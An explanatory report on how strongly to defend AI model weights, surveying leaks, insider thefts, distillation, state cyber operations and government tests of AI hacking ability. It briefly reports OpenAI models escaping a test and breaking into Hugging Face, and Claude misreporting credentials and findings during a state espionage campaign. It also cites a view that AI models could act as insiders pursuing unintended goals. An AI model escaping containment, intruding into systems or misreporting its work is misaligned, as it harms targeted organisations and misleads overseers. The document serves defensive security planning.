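# How strongly to defend AI model weights: planning for attacks already seen or for attacks to come

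## What are model weights, and what does it take to steal them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they hold almost everything that makes the model useful. Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with a very large number of connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field guided by over 100 experts, describes how training sets the weights. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the connections so that it does better. The resulting weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files, enough computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together) can run the model.

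Many of the companies with the most capable models, called frontier models, keep the weights to themselves. When a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI sends a question over the internet, the model runs on machines the company controls, and only the answer comes back. These models are called closed-weight. Other developers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weight theft means copying closed weights without permission, either by breaking in or by abusing inside access. How much effort should go into preventing it depends on what the weights are worth to a thief and who is likely to try to steal them.

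### Expensive to make, cheap to run

RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, said in its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, and it expected them to grow. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive but is awkward to send across a network unnoticed. RAND counts the size as a help to the defender because large transfers are easier to spot.

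The same study gives a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND estimated under half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), or about 750 words. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would buy close to twelve trillion words of output. These prices are old, and a thief would still need to own or rent suitable chips, but the gap is too wide for either point to matter much. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is serving customers, concludes that a competitor with a copy could offer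 the same model at negligible marginal cost.

This is also why RAND singled out the weights from an AI company's other secrets. Building a frontier model without stealing takes chips, training data and a long list of engineering improvements. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. Other secrets matter too, and some are harder to keep. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on guarding AI data centres, pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. An engineer can memorise that much, but not two terabytes of weights.

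Besides causing financial loss, theft weakens a developer's safeguards against misuse. Some safeguards surround the model: filters on what goes in and out, monitoring, and staff who can close an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic banned accounts after its Claude models were used for purposes that could support biological weapons development. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy lacks the surrounding safeguards. It keeps the trained refusals, but Bengio and colleagues report research in which retraining a model on harmful examples disabled them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes a thief then redistributing the unrestricted version at scale.

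Once a model's weights are published, there is nothing left to steal, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere once other organisations hold the weights. The two companies advise those organisations to check that nobody has tampered with the file they downloaded, which is a separate task from keeping it secret.

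Open-weight models are free, so the value of stealing a closed model depends on how far ahead of them it is. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models about a year behind the closed ones, based on figures from 2025. A theft therefore gives the thief about a year's head start, which would grow or shrink with the gap. That is probably worth a great deal to a rival company or a government, and rather less to a petty criminal.

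### Where the weights sit, and how a thief would reach them

People have to use model weights, so the weights can't stay on one disconnected machine, where they would be fairly easy to guard. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them.

During training, the weights sit on purpose-built clusters whose set-up the developer controls tightly. Researchers then study the trained model or fine-tune it, training it a little further for some purpose. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to fade. The company's staff also use the model for their own work. Serving the model to the public spreads the weights much more widely. *CloakLM* describes rented chips, shared data centres and sites in many regions, with the same weights staying in place through millions of requests. Finally, the weights may sit on a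 customer's own premises, where a separate organisation runs the model and the developer has to rely on that organisation's security as well as its own.

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip can ordinarily compute only with decrypted weights. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that the next thing to pursue was confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is using it. In mid-2024, RAND judged it not yet ready for production use.

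An outside group that wants to steal a closed model's weights first needs a foothold somewhere in the company's systems. It might trick an employee into giving up a password, or exploit a known flaw in outdated software. A better-equipped group might have a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker has not yet found or fixed. The foothold can be far from anything valuable. RAND cites the breach at LastPass, a company that stores passwords. It began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had existed for more than two years.

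From there the group collects more credentials and permissions, moving from machines that hold nothing of interest towards accounts with more privileges. It may then reach the weights through an account with permission to read them, a weakness in the software that stands between users and the files, or a forgotten second copy. RAND stresses this last possibility, because excellent protection around the main store does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

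The attacker must then exfiltrate the stolen data, which means moving it out of the owner's systems. Terabytes have to be sent over a network connection or carried out on a device. The defender can monitor the connection and limit its speed so that the transfer takes days or longer. Exfiltration is the last stage at which the defender can stop the theft, because a copy can't be recalled once it has left.

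Many real operations don't begin with a computer. RAND catalogued 38 routes of attack in nine categories, including bribery, extortion, wiretaps and armed break-in, and found that strong defenses against one category don't make up for weak defenses against another.

### Who might try

Outside attackers range from hobbyists, who mostly try whatever is unsecured, to criminal syndicates that pick a target and work on it. Insiders are people with legitimate access who steal on their own account or for an outsider who has bribed, coerced or planted them. They can skip the early stages of a theft because they already have a foothold, and perhaps permission to use the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Thiergart would add AI models themselves to the list, because a capable model working inside a data centre has an insider's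 access and may have goals its developer never intended.

An attacker can also get in through a supplier. An AI company depends on other firms for chips, software and cloud services, and an attacker who compromises one of those firms can reach the company through a product it already trusts. The supplier may be unaware of the attack.

States can do all of this at once, and they have money. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A flaw in a popular web browser might cost, say, $500,000, but a state that already holds such flaws can use them in several operations, so its next theft costs much less than that. A government whose intelligence services operate freely on home soil also has options against its own companies that foreign spies don't have.

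### Theft, leaks and distillation

Weights can also leak without being stolen, when someone who lawfully received them passes them on. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. One of Meta's language models appeared online in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral did in early 2024. A leak is as irreversible as a theft, but preventing one depends on choosing whom to trust with a copy.

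Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, so that the new one picks up some of the same ability without anyone taking the weights. The technique is legitimate and useful, but it can also be used to copy a competitor's model. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies have drawn billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies sent millions of requests through the ordinary service, often using intermediaries that hid who was asking. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because its study covers mimicking a model as well as copying its weights. The defences have little in common, however. Storing the weights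 more securely does nothing to prevent distillation, though checks on customers and their queries can hinder it.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they noted other security breaches at leading AI companies.

### Choosing which attacker to plan for

No affordable defence stops every attacker, so a developer needs a threat model, which is a statement of which attackers the defence is meant to stop and what they are assumed to be able to do. RAND warns that organisations left to themselves can reach very different conclusions about what adequate security requires. This is one reason it proposed a common scale that matches levels of defence to classes of attacker.

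A developer that builds its threat model on a demonstrated-capability basis plans for what attackers are known to have done, whether to AI companies or to other targets. One that uses a trend basis plans for what attackers are projected to be able to do by a given date. For example, a company might be designing a data centre in 2026 to open in 2029. Its security team could study recorded break-ins and defend against the methods used, or it could estimate what tools attackers will have in 2029 and defend against those, including tools that nobody has yet used.

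In practice people mix the two. RAND relied mainly on capabilities attackers had already demonstrated, with a modest allowance for trends. It included a route of attack if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts testified to uses that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented judged the route "nascent but likely". It rated how feasible each attack is at present and warned that some ratings could change substantially.

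The record of past attacks is incomplete. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on the record will therefore be too low, however careful the count. Projections of future attacks have no observed cases to set a minimum. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, so a forecast of AI-assisted attackers has to cover that whole range.

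Defending weights too little and defending them too much are both harmful. A company that defends too little may permanently lose control of its weights, since it cannot retrieve every stolen copy or restore safeguards that have been removed. It also cannot fix its security quickly once it sees the danger. Bengio and colleagues expect that coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly fast, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years.

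Too much defence takes money and engineers from other work and gets in the way of research. Even Thiergart, who wants American laboratories to have the option of the strongest security within a few years, thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce their productivity by a prohibitive amount. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. To ease this trade-off, RAND suggested giving researchers restricted software that lets them use the weights but not copy them.

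## What have attackers been seen to do to AI companies and other well-defended targets?

A developer that plans from demonstrated attacks has few public examples from AI companies. People who lawfully held model weights have leaked them. A court has convicted one engineer of stealing documents, a newspaper has reported an intrusion at OpenAI, and criminals have broken into a company that hosts models for others. Developers have complained of distillation on a very large scale. Planners who want to see what a determined state can do have to look outside the AI industry, at operations against targets such as a nuclear plant and Microsoft's cloud.

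### Weights that leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still thought the process balanced responsibility and openness.

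At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, so its size gave it little protection. The weights didn't stay valuable as a secret for long, because in July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed, which made it somewhat less precise than the original, and it carried a watermark. A watermark can help a developer identify which customer leaked a file, but by then the file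 is already public.

Meta and Mistral had both chosen to send copies of these weights outside the company, so nobody had to break in to get them. The leaks are therefore consistent with Bengio and colleagues' finding that there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

### The engineer at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that Google designed to connect them. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model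 weights.

He got past Google's monitoring with a simple method. According to the March 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also alleged that an intern used his identity card to make it look as though he was in the office while he was in China promoting his own start-up.

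Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded other files while in China. According to the indictment, he told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention his earlier uploads, which Google found at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the indictment dates the first upload to 21 May 2022, so the earlier uploads had gone undetected for about nineteen months.

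In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign state. Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts in August. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes the judge as seeing no indication "that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government". On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also included nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

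The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittals, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four other Chinese firms. One of the four, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied having invested in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

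As the verdict now stands, I think a threat model should not classify this case as Chinese state espionage.

The evidence left after the judge's review shows one employee who acted for his own profit and needed only the access his job gave him. It is a limited guide to weight theft, because his method of pasting material into a notes application would not work for terabytes of weights.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

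In early 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The breach became public in July 2024 through Cade Metz's New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. According to the article, the intruder learned about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

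OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may be right, but OpenAI has not published evidence for this or explained how the intruder got in. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

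The episode shows that an incident at a leading developer can stay out of the public record for over a year, and this one might never have become public if Metz's sources had not talked. It is little evidence of how hard it would be to steal OpenAI's weights.

### The breaches at Fireworks

The publicly known incident closest to a theft of weights came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which supplies the computing infrastructure on which more than 10,000 customers run AI models. Criminals got into its systems twice in three weeks.

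Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that steals for money. The group took billing information and "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs into an account. UNN (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says in *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* that the hackers used Fireworks' internal credentials to enter customer accounts and in some cases reached datasets and partly built AI models.

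The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later the intruders used the provider to reach those machines and run a program of their own. Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what they obtained. Инк, a Russian business magazine, is more specific and includes model weights, citing the company's statement of 9 November.

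If Инк is right, intruders have now gained access to model weights by breaking in, which would be a modest exception to the finding of Bengio and colleagues. The magazine does not say whose weights they were, but it describes Fireworks as a company that gives developers access to open models, so they were probably customers' own adaptations of models that anyone can download. Losing them could hurt a customer that had put private data or months of work into the adaptation, but it would not let anyone catch up with a frontier developer. No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public by December 2026.

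The Fireworks breach shows how an attack on one supplier can spread to its customers. Uber began notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had their personal data. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks an access key. According to Инк, the attacker obtained that key, found further credentials in the exposed information and used them to publish a malicious software extension under Cursor's name or through its accounts.

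The magazine does not say which, but Cursor said in a statement on 13 November that it had blocked the last of the activity on 1 November.

OpenAI's models carried out another break-in in July 2026, at Hugging Face, after escaping a test and with no human attacker directing them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

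A company without access to a model's weights can still query the model, and in 2026 developers published detailed accounts of rivals doing so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

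Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the companies bought access from resellers who run large pools of accounts and mix distillation requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller replaces it with another, and one reseller's network had more than 20,000 running at once. Some of the requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful training material because a new model can learn from the working as well as the result. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

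Other developers made similar complaints that month. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had bypassed its access restrictions. The White House later accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

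Almost all of these accounts come from the accusers, and only they have the logs. Anthropic also used its account to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back the same rivals. The campaigns probably happened, since three competing companies describe such similar methods. It is harder to tell how much ability they transferred, because the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned from them. For weight security, the campaigns matter mainly because a rival with a cheap substitute may have less reason to steal the weights.

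### What states have done to hard targets

*AI Security Priorities* describes leading AI developers as facing state threats that no single company can handle alone. The public cases at AI companies are almost no help in testing that claim, because none is a proven state break-in. There is much better evidence of what states have done to other organisations that took security seriously.

Stuxnet, the oldest of the well-known examples, was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, whose control systems had no connection to the internet. It most likely got in on USB drives, through contractors who worked there. It exploited four zero-days in Windows, and its makers had signed parts of it with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies so that computers would accept those parts as genuine. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed through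 their controllers while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges.

Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), who analysed the worm for the security company Symantec in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, thought that five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers, could have written it in six months. The expensive parts were probably the knowledge of the plant and the matching industrial equipment for testing the code. Reporters have attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Zetter and Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied information about the plant and helped to get the worm inside.

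A Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in June 2010. Symantec later identified an older version that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. The operation therefore went unrecognised for at least two and a half years.

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, reached its targets through a supplier, SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. The intruders were inside SolarWinds by September 2019, and from March 2020 they hid a back door in Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then signed and delivered to its customers. Up to 18,000 customers installed one of these updates, but the intruders chose only some of them to break into. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those broken into.

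Two of those companies, Microsoft and FireEye, were at least as well defended as a typical AI developer. Microsoft found that the intruders had viewed some of its source code. FireEye was a security company that governments hired to investigate break-ins, and the intruders stole the tools it used to test its clients' defences. FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, after its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. By then the intruders had been at work for at least fifteen months.

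Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told *60 Minutes* that at least a thousand engineers had probably worked on the attack. He did not explain how Microsoft arrived at the figure, and because the company had just lost source code, it had some reason to describe the attacker as formidable. The SVR's patience is better evidence of its resources. It spent months testing its changes to Orion before adding the back door, and then ignored most of the networks it could have entered.

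In June 2023, Kaspersky, a security company based in Moscow, announced that it had found spyware on several dozen of its employees' iPhones, in an attack known as Operation Triangulation. An invisible message with a malicious attachment started the infection without the phone's owner clicking on anything. *Operation Triangulation: The last (hardware) mystery* (2023), by Boris Larin and his colleagues at Kaspersky, reports that the attackers chained together four zero-days, one of which relied on a feature of Apple's chips that appears in no public documentation. The spyware could record through the microphone and copy photos and messages. Restarting the phone removed it, and the attackers then had to infect the phone again.

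The oldest traces dated from 2019, so the campaign had run for about four years. Kaspersky found it through unusual traffic on the office wireless network, since an iPhone gives its owner few ways to inspect it. Kaspersky has not named a culprit. Russia's security service blamed the United States and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied. Whoever did it had the resources to use up very rare flaws. In September 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero publicly offered up to $20 million for a complete set that would take over a phone.

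In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, which let it forge the tokens that the service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for organisations too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

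The State Department was the first to notice, in June 2023, through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on logs that Microsoft then supplied only to customers on more expensive plans. The Board estimated that the group had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft's leading theory was that the group stole the key in 2021, but Microsoft had not established how. The Board blamed a series of avoidable mistakes at Microsoft, including its failure to retire the old key.

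This operation is probably the most relevant of the four to model weights. The group obtained one of the most sensitive files held by one of the world's largest technology companies, and the company could not say how or when. But model weights are much larger than a signing key, so the operation is a better guide to how attackers might get in than to how they might get the weights out.

States can also be victims. Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, ran a unit that developed hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said he took at least eight components of such tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. According to TechCrunch's report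 on the court papers, he had full access to the company's secure networks and carried the files out on an external hard drive. A portable drive can also hold a frontier model's weights.

### Which routes recur

The table compares the cases. Its times run from the earliest known activity to discovery, so they are minimums wherever investigators might still find older traces.

| Incident | Attacker | Route | What the attacker got | Time undetected |
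|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Anonymous | Copies shared with approved researchers | Full weights | Public at once |
| Mistral leak, 2024 | Customer's employee | Copy shared with a customer | Compressed weights of an older model | Days after posting |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Private individual, in OpenAI's view | Internal messaging system; entry method not public | Details of technology design | Not public |
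| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | Insider | His own access and a personal cloud account | Over 2,000 pages on chips and infrastructure | About 19 months |
| Fireworks, early October 2026 | Criminal group | Internal credentials | Billing data, digital keys and reportedly partly built models | Not public |
| Fireworks, late October 2026 | Criminals | Cloud supplier | Customer data, datasets and reportedly weights | About a day |
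| Distillation of Claude, reported 2026 | Rival developers, in Anthropic's account | Fraudulent accounts on the ordinary service | Over 16 million exchanges | Varied; one campaign caught while running |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | United States and Israel, in press reports | Contractors, USB drives and zero-days | Control of centrifuges | At least two and a half years |
| SolarWinds, found 2020 | Russian intelligence | Software supplier's updates | Source code, security tools and government data | At least 15 months |
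| Operation Triangulation, found 2023 | Unnamed, probably a state | Four zero-days in iPhones | Recordings, photos and messages | About four years |
| Storm-0558, found 2023 | Group linked to China | Stolen signing key | Email, including about 60,000 State Department messages | At least six weeks; the key perhaps two years |
| L3Harris (Williams), 2022–25 | Insider | His own access and an external drive | At least eight components of hacking tools | Up to three years |

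Attackers with very different means have repeatedly used credentials, insiders and suppliers. Criminals used credentials to get into Fireworks' customer accounts, and Storm-0558 used a stolen key to forge credentials. Ding and Williams were insiders, so they didn't need to break in. The SVR got into FireEye through a supplier, and criminals got into Fireworks the same way. A developer doesn't need a forecast to justify defending against these routes, because attackers have already used them.

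Three methods in the table appear only in operations by states or by attackers who look like states: the chain of four zero-days that reached into a phone's hardware, the worm that crossed into a disconnected network, and the back door that the SVR planted in thousands of networks to use about a hundred. Criminals can also use a single zero-day, as a gang called Cl0p did in 2023 when it exploited one in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. Ding and Williams also went undetected for long periods, so avoiding detection for a long time isn't a sign of a state. The table can include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed.

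None of these state operations is publicly known to have moved terabytes out of a closely monitored data store, as stealing a frontier model would require. But there is an older precedent. In *Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project*, published in the Wall Street Journal in 2009, Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter after entering through contractors' networks. The intruders encrypted the data on its way out, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had taken. They apparently did not reach the aircraft's most sensitive systems, which were on computers with no internet connection.

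## How far has AI raised what attackers can do?

The operations against Natanz and SolarWinds took skilled teams months of work, and few attackers can assemble such teams. If AI can do enough of that work, many more attackers could attempt something similar. A developer that bases its plans on trends therefore needs to know how much of an attack AI can already carry out and how quickly that is changing. Government testers have measured this in controlled conditions, and investigators have described how criminals and spies use AI in practice. So far, the test results have improved faster than the methods used in real attacks.

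### Timing models against human experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of AISI's measures is a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of hacking task the model can complete reliably, based on how long the task would take a human expert.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In each task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, for example by attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model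 would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Every model gets 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results stay comparable over time. AISI allows up to 100 million in its larger simulations, and a well-funded attacker could use more, so the horizons understate what the models can do.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Over the three years it might take to design and build a data centre, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 23-fold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 200-fold.

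Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI estimates that six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks are now too easy to settle this, because the longest takes 12 hours and AISI can't measure where a model would start to fail if it nearly always succeeds.

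The estimates also rest on a small number of models, and AISI has few human timings for the longest tasks. Still, leaving out any single model only moves the February figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also found a doubling time of 4.2 months in data from METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering. Four to five months is therefore a fairly reliable estimate for the period up to early 2026, but AISI warns against treating the curve as a prediction.

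### Attacking a whole network

Someone stealing weights would have to chain many such tasks across many machines. AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The best-known range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version later finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that no model had solved before.

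These networks are much easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody is defending them, they lack common defensive software, and the test doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alerts. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that the test could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

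AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than the other two ranges do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research domains, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

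AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
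| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

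AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, since they could well do better with a larger budget or a human guide. But their chances against a real company could be lower than in the test, because several features made it easier than AISI intended or than a real network would be. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The simulated network had automated protection but no security team to investigate alerts or respond. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation.

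Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as finding no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without help.

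A model finishes Zero Energy when it recovers an administrator's password hash, which is a short string of characters. To steal weights, a thief who had got that far into an AI company would still have to find and exfiltrate them, which AISI has not measured.

### AI in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it believed was the first large espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

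Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so its operators had to check its results. Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to check the account or look for the same group in their own systems. Dan Goodin collected several objections for Ars Technica that month. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers were getting so much more out of the models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, pointed out that the group had used existing tools and invented nothing.

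Even if the 80 to 90% figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret, because most steps in an intrusion are routine and the few decisions left to people may have required the most judgement. The campaign is good evidence that AI can save a state group a lot of labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace the group's most skilled people.

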